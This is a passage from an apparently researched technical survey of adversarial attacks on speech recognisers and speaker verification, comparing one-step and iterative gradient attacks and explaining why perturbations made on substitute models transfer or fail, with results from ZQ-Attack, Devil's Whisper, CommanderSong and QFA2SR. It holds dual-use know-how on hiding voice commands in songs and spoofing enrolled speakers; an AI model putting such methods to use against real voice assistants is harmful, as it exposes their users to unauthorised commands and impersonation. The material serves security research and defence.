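The target recurrent network could not serve as the source of the gradient. It gives one answer at the end of the recording, so the gradient for an early sample has to pass back through every later slice, and it typically shrinks at each one. If each slice kept 90% of it, only about 0.003% would be left after 100 slices. In the trained network, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of 96,000 samples, so changing those samples by the full ε has almost no effect. Recognisers trained with CTC loss have less of this problem because they produce an output for every slice.

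Gong and Poellabauer therefore replaced the recurrent layers with convolutional ones, computed the perturbations on that version and tested them on both networks:

| Task | ε | Convolutional network, before → after | Recurrent network, before → after | Error rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Sad or angry speech | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
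| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

Emotion recognition accuracy was close to chance, while the convolutional network still identified gender and speaker much better than chance. The perturbations were not especially quiet. The samples ranged from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.02 corresponds to 0.04 on the usual scale from −1 to 1.

More recent results vary widely between tasks. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* gives the margin by which its own method beat each older attack. The older attacks' success rates work out as follows:

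| Task | Goal | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | Targeted | 12.2% | 30.2% | 92.2% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | Untargeted | 44.9% | 50.1% | 94.7% |
| Sound scenes (DCASE2019) | Untargeted | 84.0% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| Speaker verification (LibriSpeech) | Untargeted | 9.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% |

FGSM is nearly as good as PGD at causing untargeted errors on environmental sounds, though the scene classifier may have been an easier target because it was only 76.65% accurate on unaltered audio. On speaker verification, FGSM almost always fails while PGD almost always succeeds, even though the model is open and the attacker doesn't need a specific output. One-step attacks can therefore be weak on audio even when they don't have to produce a sentence.

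### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

The gap seems to persist on newer recognisers. In *Decoding Deception*, G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) ran untargeted FGSM on Whisper and on wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook model that reads raw samples. At ε = 0.001, the word error rate rose only from 5.60% to 5.66% on the smallest Whisper model, and from 3.28% to 3.89% on wav2vec 2.0. At ε = 0.06, the rates were 64.80% and 45.37%, while a compact version of Whisper's large model had a lower rate of 37.72%.

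Those larger perturbations were probably much louder than the paper reports. Making ε 60 times as large should lower the SNR by about 36 dB, but the FGSM results for wav2vec 2.0 show a drop of only 20 dB, to 21.6 dB. Another table in the same paper lists an SNR of 6 dB for ε = 0.06, which is consistent with a 36 dB drop.

The 200-step PGD attack on Whisper from the previous section had a much larger effect than FGSM with a quieter perturbation. It reached 87.8% on the smallest English model at an SNR of 40 dB, while FGSM added 0.06 percentage points on the smallest model in the 2025 test at the louder level of 35 dB. Besides using different numbers of steps, the attacks altered different things. G and colleagues describe applying FGSM to acoustic features, while the PGD attack altered the waveform. G and colleagues did not compare FGSM and PGD at equal loudness, and they used 350 steps of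 PGD when they wanted the model to output a particular sentence.

Other tests from 2026 use iterative attacks. *TransferBreaker* runs PGD for 1,000 steps on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a word error rate of 61% for PGD on an undefended Whisper model. Both papers include attacks with "FGSM" in their names, such as MI-FGSM, but these are iterative variants that carry momentum from one step to the next.

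The extra steps take time. G and colleagues generated an untargeted FGSM example in under 10 seconds, while a targeted PGD example took 5 to 10 minutes. Generation takes much longer if the audio must still work when played through a loudspeaker across a room. For this setting, Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, extended Carlini and Wagner's method by simulating more than 700 rooms at every step. Running 10,000 steps took just over two days. His most successful recording, which took 11.5 hours to generate, produced the exact target text in four of ten playbacks.

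## Why do gradients from a substitute model often fail on the target?

An adversarial example made on a substitute model transfers if it also works on the target. Transfer succeeds often enough on image classifiers to be a standard attack method. On speech recognisers, it usually fails if the attacker wants the target to output a specific sentence, even when the two models are nearly identical.

### Why researchers expected transfer

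Early work on adversarial images showed that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how often this happened between two copies of the same network, trained from different random weights on photographs in about a thousand categories. An FGSM image that fooled one copy also fooled the other 56–58% of the time.

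One hypothesis is that every network gets much of the space of possible inputs wrong, so two networks fail on many of the same inputs. The earlier linear calculation also suggests that attacks can transfer between networks on photographs, because the signs of the substitute's gradient only have to match the target's somewhat more often than chance.

An attacker can train a substitute on the target's answers to queries, without the target's training data. This is harder for speech than for images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that speech recognisers need much more training data, so a substitute learns very little from a few hundred queries. An attacker can instead use a public recogniser and hope that it is similar enough to the target.

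### Near-identical copies of DeepSpeech

To test how similar a substitute must be to its target for attacks to transfer, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, made the two as alike as they could. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on the same recordings of read English with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Each model took about two days to train and reached a word error rate of 8%.

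One experiment ran the Carlini and Wagner attack for 1,000 steps on 98 recordings that every model transcribed correctly. It used 11 target phrases, including "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". The attack produced 17,243 examples that worked on the substitute, but none produced the chosen phrase on another model, even among that model's ten most likely transcriptions. The result was the same when the models were also trained with the same seed.

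The Carlini and Wagner attack tends to stop when the substitute barely returns the phrase, so its examples might have too little margin to work on another model. Abdullah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PGD and kept only examples that the substitute transcribed with confidence above 0.9. None of the 239,968 examples transferred.

These totals overstate the number of independent trials, because 98 recordings and 11 phrases give only 1,078 combinations, and the software could save several versions of the same example at different steps. Still, if even 1% of the combinations had transferred, about ten would have shown up.

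Some examples did transfer when the target text was very close to what the model already returned. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the model's second most likely text might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Abdullah and colleagues used such runners-up as targets:

| Target text | Low-confidence examples that transferred | High-confidence examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| The model's second most likely text | 6.5% | 40% |
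| The model's third most likely text | 3.0% | 31% |
| A phrase chosen by the attacker | 0% | 0% |

Two models trained separately draw their decision boundaries in slightly different places. An adversarial example that fools the substitute with low confidence lies just past the substitute's boundary, so a small difference in the target's boundary can leave it correctly classified. A high-confidence example lies further past the boundary and is more likely to transfer, but its perturbation is also louder.

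Kong and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Audio*, had already found this failure between two releases of DeepSpeech with the same structure but different weights. They made 100 recordings that version 0.1.0 transcribed as a hidden phrase. Neither version 0.2.0 nor the commercial services of Google, IBM and iFlytek returned the phrase for any of them. Kong and Zhang proposed using this failure to send secret messages that only the owner of the right model can read.

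All of these tests counted an attack as successful only if the target returned the chosen text, so they don't show whether the transcripts were wrong in other ways. Olivier and Raj measured both outcomes for transfer between models trained only on transcribed speech. They made untargeted examples with PGD at an SNR of 25 dB and targeted ones with the Carlini and Wagner attack:

| Substitute → target | Target's normal word error rate | Word error rate under untargeted PGD | Targeted attack: word error rate against the chosen sentence |
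|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer → LSTM | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM → Transformer | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| LSTM → LSTM with the same encoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |

In the last column, a successful attack would have a rate near zero. Sharing the encoder, the part of the network that converts audio into internal features, between the substitute and the target made the untargeted attack highly effective but barely helped the targeted one. The substitute's gradient therefore contains enough information about the target to cause word errors, but not enough to produce a particular sentence. Targeted examples transferred much better between some models with self-supervised pretraining.

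### Randomness in GPU training

Abdullah and colleagues attribute failed transfer between models trained with the same seed to graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. The order matters because computers round after every operation. In the 32-bit format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. Such differences are usually tiny, but each training update builds on the one before, and after days of training the two models have different weights and decision boundaries.

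This explains how two models with the same seed can differ, but not why the difference makes the attack fail. Image classifiers trained from different seeds differ at least as much, yet adversarial images transfer between them. A full explanation has to identify a property of speech recognisers that makes attacks on them more sensitive to small differences between models.

### What makes a sentence harder to transfer than a label

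Some of the same researchers looked for the cause by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) first tried this on DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate was 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, that only had to recognise the spoken numbers one to nine. Like DeepSpeech, it computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent layer and assigned a letter to each slice of audio.

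They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed. On each copy, they ran an iterative attack for up to 500 steps to turn every number into every other number, and kept only examples with a confidence above 0.99. They set no hard limit on the loudness of the perturbation, which made transfer easier. They then repeated the whole procedure for each change to the recogniser:

| Version | Targeted examples that transferred |
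|---|---|
| Unchanged small recogniser | 42% |
| MFCCs replaced by trainable layers | 60% |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per slice | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers instead of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |

Replacing the letter-by-letter output with a single label had the largest effect. A classifier makes one decision about the whole recording, while a recogniser makes one for every slice, and errors in a few slices can change the word. If a one-second recording has 50 independent slices, each with a 98% chance of giving the intended letter on the target, all 50 will be right only 36% of the time. Merging repeated letters removes some of these errors, but usually not a wrong letter in the middle of a word. The result is also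 consistent with speaker recognition, where the output is one identity and, according to Abdullah and colleagues, targeted attacks do transfer.

The chance of transfer also falls with each added word, because every word has to transfer. If each number transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, four in a row will all transfer 3.1% of the time, close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the average length in English according to Abdullah and colleagues, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

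Phrase length can't fully explain the DeepSpeech result, though. Based on length alone, about 7% of the examples with the three-word phrase "open the door" should have transferred, but none of the 2,253 did. DeepSpeech's larger vocabulary and network presumably account for the rest.

A vocabulary of 30 words contains more words similar to the intended one, so a perturbation that moves the output roughly towards that word is more likely to produce a different one. Part of the 23-percentage-point drop may have another cause, because the models trained on 30 words also agreed with one another less often on unaltered recordings (87% of the time, compared with 92% for the original version). Abdullah and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain the drop.

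The experiment shows that the recurrent layer affects transfer, but not how. One plausible reason is that the layer keeps a running summary of the recording, so a small difference between two models early on can affect everything after it. A convolutional layer uses only nearby slices, which keeps such differences local. Abdullah and colleagues expect the LSTM layers in real recognisers to block transfer even more, but they tested only the simplest kind of recurrent layer.

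One suggestion is that MFCCs discard fine detail in the spectrum and so help the network learn smoother decision boundaries. The evidence is that without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, as if the longer attack had adapted too closely to the substitute. With MFCCs, the rate stayed the same. But the rate was lower with MFCCs throughout, and the lack of a decline doesn't explain why.

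The processing steps and the form of the output seem to affect transfer more than whether the input is a sound or a picture. Abdullah and colleagues took pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, laid the rows of each end to end and fed the resulting list of numbers to the speech pipeline as if it were audio. Targeted examples transferred less than half as often as with real audio. The task was unnatural for the network, because flattening a picture puts vertically neighbouring pixels far apart and MFCCs make little sense for pixels. With an ordinary image classifier of about the same size, the transfer rate for handwritten digits was 100%.

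It is uncertain how far these results apply to full-size recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues also trained several large models without a recurrent layer, using about 1,000 hours of read speech, and none of their adversarial examples transferred. Removing the layer had doubled the transfer rate in the small recogniser but made no visible difference in the large ones. The layer may still reduce transfer in large models, but if other obstacles already keep the rate at zero, its effect can't be seen or measured. It is also unknown whether the effects of the different factors add up, because the experiment changed only one factor at a time.

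If the factors do carry over, a developer can't easily remove them. A general-purpose recogniser has to produce long sequences from a large vocabulary, which also gives it some protection from targeted transfer. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that existing gradient attacks are unlikely to transfer a chosen sentence to real recognisers. Attacks that exploit the signal-processing steps do transfer, and the paper recommends more research on them.

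### Overfitting to the substitute

Chen and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that the examples in the DeepSpeech test failed because the attack had fitted them too closely to the substitute, and that a better attack would transfer.

An adversarial perturbation can overfit to the substitute model, much as a model can memorise its training data. Part of the substitute's gradient reflects features of speech that any good recogniser uses, and part reflects quirks of its own weights. An attack that runs for 1,000 steps keeps any change that lowers the substitute's loss, whichever part it exploits. The Carlini and Wagner attack then makes the perturbation quieter, which removes whatever isn't needed to fool the substitute, even if it would have been needed to fool another model.

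Kong and Zhang's results show that small changes to the audio can disable a perturbation even on the model it was made to attack. When they added white noise at an SNR of 20 dB, that model no longer returned the hidden phrase for any of the 100 recordings. When they instead added an echo or filtered out the highest frequencies, only one recording in 100 still worked. A perturbation this fragile is unlikely to work on a different model.

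The remedy is to make the attack work under varying conditions. Chen and colleagues used the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but added a noise model and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They tried to hide ten phrases in two-second clips of songs, and saved an example every ten steps. Five of the phrases transferred to at least one other system:

| Phrase | Examples that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Transferred to DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Transferred to Microsoft's programming interface |
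|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

Chen and colleagues used a much looser definition of success than Abdullah and colleagues. They counted an example if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's five, so the table doesn't show how often the system would have acted on the command. The perturbations were also loud, with SNRs of roughly 4 to 12 dB. At 5 dB, the added sound has about a third of the music's power. The examples for each phrase came from a single clip, so 141 successes are closer to variations of one success than to independent results.

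Similarity between models can't explain which adversarial examples transfer. "Turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's unknown system 87 times out of 92 but never on the next version of DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues suggest that an example transfers when the hidden phrase has strong features, meaning ones close to those of real speech. They found that in examples made from clips of one or two seconds, the letters of "weather" were spaced much as they are in synthesised speech. In a longer clip, an attack could squeeze the word into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone can say it, and the substitute would still accept it. If they are right, an attack transfers better partly by adding something closer to an actual recording of the phrase, which would also make it easier for people to notice.

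Other researchers also blame overfitting. *TransAudio* (2023) describes it as a common obstacle to transfer, and *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) gives it as the reason examples lose their effect on unseen models. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports two changes to the Carlini and Wagner attack that greatly improved transfer. The first keeps the loudness limit fixed instead of lowering it after each success. The second leaves dropout on during the attack. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the perturbation can't depend on any one of them. Both changes should help if overfitting was the problem.

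Not all the evidence fits. The PGD examples in the DeepSpeech test had high confidence and a fixed limit, but none transferred. In the small digit recogniser with MFCCs, running the attack longer didn't reduce transfer, although it should have if the examples were becoming overfitted. The two explanations are compatible, since a long sentence gives the attack more chances to fail, and overfitting makes each failure more likely. A direct test would run the noise-resistant attack on the near-identical DeepSpeech models and count only exact matches, but neither group did this.

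### The CommanderSong case

CommanderSong, an attack that Yuan and colleagues published in 2018, hides voice commands in songs. Its examples were made for a model from Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. Some of them worked on iFlytek's commercial recogniser, but they failed on DeepSpeech.

Abdullah and colleagues think iFlytek was probably using a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the same Kaldi model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only moderately, so the decision boundaries would have stayed much the same. Chen and colleagues credit the transfer to the random noise that CommanderSong added while optimising its examples, which made them less specific to Kaldi.

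Later work shows that fine-tuned models remain vulnerable to attacks built on the original model. *TransferBreaker* made untargeted examples on public recognisers and tried them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the weakness remained even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. This makes Abdullah and colleagues' explanation plausible, though CommanderSong was a targeted attack, which is harder to transfer. The failure on DeepSpeech suggests that noise alone wasn't enough to make the examples work on every model. Outsiders can't tell whether the explanation is right without knowing what iFlytek was running.

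### One step against many

All of these speech experiments used iterative attacks, so they don't directly show how well FGSM transfers. FGSM almost never makes the substitute output a chosen sentence, so there is rarely a successful targeted attack to transfer. For untargeted attacks, the overfitting explanation suggests that FGSM might transfer better than iterative attacks, since a single step has less opportunity to adapt to the substitute.

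Kurakin and colleagues found such an advantage on images. They compared FGSM with two iterative attacks, using 1,000 photographs and a limit of 16 on pixel values from 0 to 255. One attack repeated the FGSM step 20 times at a smaller size. The other also took 20 steps but moved towards the category that the network considered least likely. The table gives results for the two copies of the same network, with a range for the two directions of transfer:

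| Attack | Share of examples fooling the first copy that also fooled the second | Second copy's error rate on all altered images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56–58% | 52% |
| Repeated FGSM | 41–46% | 50–51% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely category | 13–15% | 32–35% |

The last attack fooled the network it was made on more than 99% of the time but transferred the worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of one network, but they didn't investigate further. They concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice against a black box.

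The evidence for that is weaker than the transfer rates make it look. The rates in the middle column include only images that fooled the substitute. Repeated FGSM fooled the substitute more often, so its successes probably include images that are harder to push over the decision boundary. On all 1,000 images, FGSM and repeated FGSM caused almost the same error rate on the target. FGSM did clearly better only under a stricter measure, which counts an error when the correct category isn't among the network's five best guesses. By that measure, the target's error rate was 28–29% with FGSM and 17–19% with repeated FGSM.

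Taking many steps doesn't by itself prevent an attack from transferring. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, computed gradients on several copies of each image with the pixel values scaled down, to keep the attack from fitting one exact input. They also used momentum to look ahead before each step. Their iterative attacks transferred better than earlier gradient attacks.

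In a test on speech, by contrast, iterative attacks transferred better than FGSM. *MIXPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023) tested untargeted examples made on one recogniser against another, mainly to evaluate a defence. The undefended target had a word error rate of 28.78% on unaltered speech. Transferred FGSM examples raised it to just under 40%, an iterative version with momentum to 41.44%, and 50 steps of PGD to 46.43%.

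PGD's lead seems to come mostly from being a stronger attack. With the target's own gradient, FGSM raised the word error rate to 48.70%, while PGD raised it to 69.69% after 20 steps and 75.61% after 100. Both attacks kept very roughly 40–50% of that damage when the gradient came from the substitute. PGD therefore doesn't appear to have overfitted to the substitute much more than FGSM did, at least between these two recognisers and at the one very small limit Huq and colleagues tested (ε = 0.00004).

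## When do gradients from a substitute model succeed?

Attackers have used gradients from substitute models to make unseen speech recognisers return much of a chosen sentence. The clearest successes involve self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio from the rest. Developers then tune the network on transcribed speech. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two well-known models of this kind, have nearly the same architecture but learn to predict different things about the hidden audio.

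### Transfer between pretrained recognisers

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj altered 85 recordings of read English, each three to seven seconds long. For each recording, they picked a target sentence of similar length, such as "What can this mean she said to herself". They took 10,000 gradient steps to lower the summed loss of two substitutes, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They kept the perturbation from the step with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec Base, whose gradient they never used. Developers use validation data in a similar way, to stop training before a model overfits. The altered recordings had an average SNR of 30 dB.

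They then tested the recordings on 12 other recognisers. Their targeted score is 100% minus the word error rate against the chosen sentence, so a score of 60% means that roughly six words in ten were right, not that six recordings in ten gave the exact sentence. Their untargeted score is the word error rate against the correct transcript, capped at 100%.

| Recognisers tested | Audio used for pretraining | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
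|---|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained models | Same collections as the substitutes | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | One of the same collections and two others | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, another version | A different collection | 19.7% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | None | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Five of the first six models belong to the same families as the three models used to make the examples. The sixth, UniSpeech-SAT, had a targeted score of 50.4%.

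The 6–8% in the last row may mostly reflect words that two English sentences share by chance. When the researchers made the perturbation 8 dB louder, these scores fell to 1–4%, while the scores of seven of the eight pretrained models rose. The untargeted damage to the four models was still severe, although three of them normally get fewer than 4% of words wrong. A perturbation can therefore ruin a transcript without bringing it noticeably closer to the attacker's sentence.

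Part of the targeted success came from the language models used in decoding. Without them, targeted success against the first six recognisers was 40–64% instead of 50–81%. The target sentences were ordinary English, so a language model that corrected unlikely wording often completed the attacker's sentence.

### Testing the effect of pretraining

To find out whether pretraining was the cause, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with 60,000 hours of pretraining, 960 hours or none. They used one substitute at a time, ran the attack for 1,000 steps and scored the output by character. They estimated that two random sentences would score about 15–20%, so only higher scores suggest that an attack partly worked. These are the results for models tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech:

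| Substitute | Target | Targeted score, by character |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 25–47% |
| Pretrained | Not pretrained | 7–11% |
| Not pretrained | Pretrained | 2–3% |
| Not pretrained | Not pretrained | 19–23% |

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on normal speech, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers added two pretrained models tuned on only ten hours and one hour of transcribed speech. These had error rates of 11.1% and 24.5%, but attacks from the large pretrained substitutes still scored 37–43% on them, so low accuracy alone doesn't protect a model. Attacks made on these two models scored only 3–13% on the large pretrained models, so low accuracy does make a model a poor substitute.

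Attacks made with a single substitute rarely produced the target words, even when they moved the transcript's characters closer to the target. Examples made on the small wav2vec 2.0 model had a word-level score of zero on every HuBERT and Data2Vec model. HuBERT Large was the best substitute, with word-level scores of 39% on both wav2vec 2.0 Large and Data2Vec Large. The 85-recording experiment used two substitutes, ten times as many steps and a separate model to choose the final perturbation, so its higher scores can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

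Dropout in the substitute also helped. Without it, the substitute's loss fell faster, but the loss on the unseen pretrained model ended up much higher. The published curves follow only one recording, so they aren't a reliable measure of the effect's size. On a model without pretraining, the loss stayed high even with dropout.

### The shared-features hypothesis

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj suggest that pretraining gives different models more features in common. Speech contains many redundant cues, and people can follow it even after a filter has removed most of its frequencies. A network trained only to transcribe can therefore use a subset of the cues, and two networks may use different subsets. Pretraining a network to predict hidden audio requires it to use more of the cues, so the cues used by two pretrained networks should overlap more. A perturbation that depends on many features at once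 would then be more likely to fool both.

They did not measure the overlap, which they say would be difficult. They tested a related idea, that attacks transfer less well when the attacker specifies the output more precisely. On an image classifier with ten categories, more than 30% of attacks transferred when the attacker chose only the top category. As the attacker fixed more of the category ranking, the score fell to about 10%, which is what guessing would give. The same attacks still scored above 95% on the substitute.

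An easier goal for speech attacks is to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise unchanged transcript. Among five small recognisers trained from different random seeds, without pretraining, an average of 18% of these attacks transferred. A one-word change can therefore transfer between models that appear to resist whole-sentence attacks. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that longer targets need more overlap, but it doesn't show that pretraining provides that overlap. The lower scores on models pretrained on other collections suggest that shared data may matter too.

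### Combining unlike substitutes

Averaging the gradients of K substitutes reduces overfitting because the parts specific to each model partly cancel out, while the part common to all recognisers stays the same. If the model-specific parts are independent, their average is smaller than a single one by a factor of √K.

Suppose the private part is typically r times as large as the shared part in every model, including the target, and that both parts are independent and normally distributed across the audio samples. An FGSM step that uses the signs of the averaged gradient then has this fraction of the predicted gain from the target's own gradient:

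1 / √((1 + r²)(1 + r²/K))

For r = 3, one substitute gives 10% of the gain and four give about 18%. An unlimited number would give only 32%, because the target's private part remains unknown.

Averaging gradients from several substitute models works only if the parts specific to each model are independent. Models with the same architecture and training data share many quirks, and averaging keeps those quirks along with the part of the gradient that transfers to the target. Substitutes of different kinds are less likely to share them. An attacker can also reject any perturbation that fails on even one substitute, and the ones that remain are more likely to succeed on an unseen model.

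### ZQ-Attack

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* applies this idea to short commands hidden in songs. Its attack, ZQ-Attack, uses four substitute models, two built on convolutional networks and two on Transformers. It adjusts the perturbation on each model in turn, in random order, taking into account the changes already made for the others. The attacker sends no queries to the target while making the examples.

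The researchers tried ten commands, including "call my wife" and "open the door":

| Targets | Commands that worked on each target | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Four online speech services | 10 out of 10 | 21.9 dB |
| 16 open recognisers | 10 out of 10 | 19.7 dB |
| Siri and Alexa, through a loudspeaker | 10 out of 10 | 15.8 dB |

A command counted as a success if at least one version of the altered audio made the target return exactly that command. On the open recognisers, an average of 65% of the versions worked. An attacker who can't query the target doesn't know in advance which versions will work, and may have to try several. For the two voice assistants, the researchers made ten versions of each command and played each version up to three times from about 10 centimetres away. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked.

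Some of these targets resembled the substitutes. Ten of the 16 open recognisers were larger versions of them, and OpenAI's online service ran Whisper large-v2, whose weights are public. But a shared architecture did not guarantee transfer. Citrinet and Conformer-CTC were both used as substitutes, yet only 16% of the examples worked on the medium version of Citrinet, while more than 90% worked for every command on the medium version of Conformer-CTC.

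### How much of ZQ-Attack comes from gradients?

ZQ-Attack starts with a synthesised recording of the command, mixed into the song at the lowest volume at which all four substitutes still recognise it. The example therefore works on the substitutes before the first gradient step. The gradient steps then improve it, while part of the loss function keeps its MFCCs close to those of the spoken command.

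A target may return the command partly because the command is in the audio. The researchers noticed that more accurate recognisers seemed easier to attack, and suggested that they were better at picking up subtle perturbations. One would expect this if the perturbation were faint speech. When 38 people listened through headphones, they reported background speech in 46% of cases, but could identify only 23% of the commands after a second listen. Through a laptop's speakers, the figures were 15% and 4%.

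The researchers also tested KENKU, an earlier attack that alters audio to bring its MFCCs closer to those of the spoken command. It succeeded in 27 of 40 combinations of command and online service, though with an average SNR of only 12.7 dB. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded in none of them. Resemblance to the spoken command therefore seems to explain much of the transfer.

The substitute gradients probably contribute too. ZQ-Attack succeeded for 81% of commands on average with one substitute and 100% with four. The examples made with four were also 5.4 dB quieter. The starting recording can't explain the lower volume, because it has to be at least as loud to work on four models as on one. The gradient steps must have allowed quieter perturbations to succeed.

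ZQ-Attack is good evidence that hidden commands can transfer between different kinds of recogniser. It is weaker evidence that a substitute's gradient can produce a sentence from scratch, because the main experiments don't include the direct test of sending the starting mixture to each target without any gradient steps. ZQ-Attack also suggests that self-supervised pretraining isn't necessary for every targeted attack, since developers usually train the four types of substitute on transcribed speech alone.

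### Fitting a substitute to the target

An attacker who can query the target can train a local substitute on its answers instead of relying on public models that may differ from it. Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack, does this and then uses the substitute's gradients. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* recounts that the attack worked on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo.

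The ZQ-Attack paper reports a success rate for these targeted attacks of about 60% for audio files and 50% for sound played through the air, with around 1,500 queries. That is far too few queries to copy a general speech recogniser, but the substitute only has to behave like the target on audio close to a few chosen commands.

Devil's Whisper requires the attacker to query the target model and see its scores while preparing the audio. The attacker then has some evidence that the substitute and the target agree on the commands used in the attack.

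### Speaker recognition

Speaker recognition should be an easier case for transfer, because the output is a single identity. The system accepts a recording if its similarity to a stored voice exceeds a threshold. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system accepts the recording as one particular person, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the system accepts it as any enrolled speaker.

Ordinary transfer still works poorly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *QFA2SR*, found success rates below 6% on most targets, even when the substitute had the same architecture, training data, input features and scoring method. Their own attack, also called QFA2SR, did much better without querying the target while generating examples. On Microsoft Azure, it succeeded in 89.6% of targeted attacks and 99.6% of untargeted ones. On Jingdong's service, 96% of targeted attacks succeeded when allowed up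 to four attempts. When they played the audio to three voice assistants, 46–70% of targeted attacks succeeded.

QFA2SR changes the loss, the way it combines substitutes, and the audio itself. The usual classification losses compare the chosen speaker's score with the other speakers' scores, so an attack can reduce the loss just by lowering the other scores. That doesn't help if the target system rejects the voice because the chosen speaker's score is below the threshold. The losses that transferred better raise the chosen speaker's score directly or compare it with the threshold.

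The substitutes' losses also need weighting. Some scoring methods give numbers between −1 and 1, while others have no upper or lower limit, so if the attack just adds the losses, the model with the largest numbers can dominate the total. Chen and colleagues found that equal weights sometimes made transfer worse than using a single substitute, so they rescaled each loss by its running average and spread.

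To reduce overfitting, they also changed the audio at random during the attack, for example by adding noise or echoes, altering the speed or removing frequencies.

The attacker in these experiments has an advantage that an attacker of a speech recogniser lacks. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has recordings of the target speaker, perhaps from public videos, and can use them to enrol that person in the substitute systems. These recordings may differ from those used to enrol the speaker in the target system, but they contain information about the voice that system will accept.

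### Untargeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

More recent speech recognition studies have improved untargeted transfer by looking for features that different models share. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) adds a term to the loss of existing targeted attacks. The term pulls the audio's representation in WavLM, a pretrained speech model, towards that of a recording of the target sentence. The researchers found that WavLM's lower layers, which capture basic acoustic patterns, helped more than its higher layers.

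They made the examples on DeepSpeech 2 and tested them on three other recognisers. Although the attack aimed for a chosen sentence, they counted it as a success on these recognisers if more than half the characters differed from the original text. These are therefore untargeted success rates:

| Target | Carlini and Wagner attack | With the WavLM term |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| iFlytek | 26.0% | 62.0% |
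| Whisper large-v3 | 29.5% | 60.0% |

The perturbations were loud, with an SNR of about 9 dB in both columns, but loudness alone probably doesn't explain the damage. With the WavLM term, the word error rate on Whisper large-v3 was 77%, whereas white noise as loud as the speech gave only 33% in the earlier test on Whisper's largest model. The researchers left improving targeted transfer to future work.

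In June 2026, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tested transfer for an attack on live speech. The attacker's software listens to the first one to four seconds, and a language model predicts the next words. A separate network then generates a perturbation for a three-second stretch of speech that the software hasn't heard yet. Xie and colleagues trained this network with gradients from one recogniser and tested it on another, at an SNR of 20 dB. Without an attack, both recognisers had a word error rate of about 2%:

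| Substitute → target | 1 second heard | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 → itself | 35.6% | 32.7% | 22.7% | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 → HuBERT | 19.1% | 19.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% |
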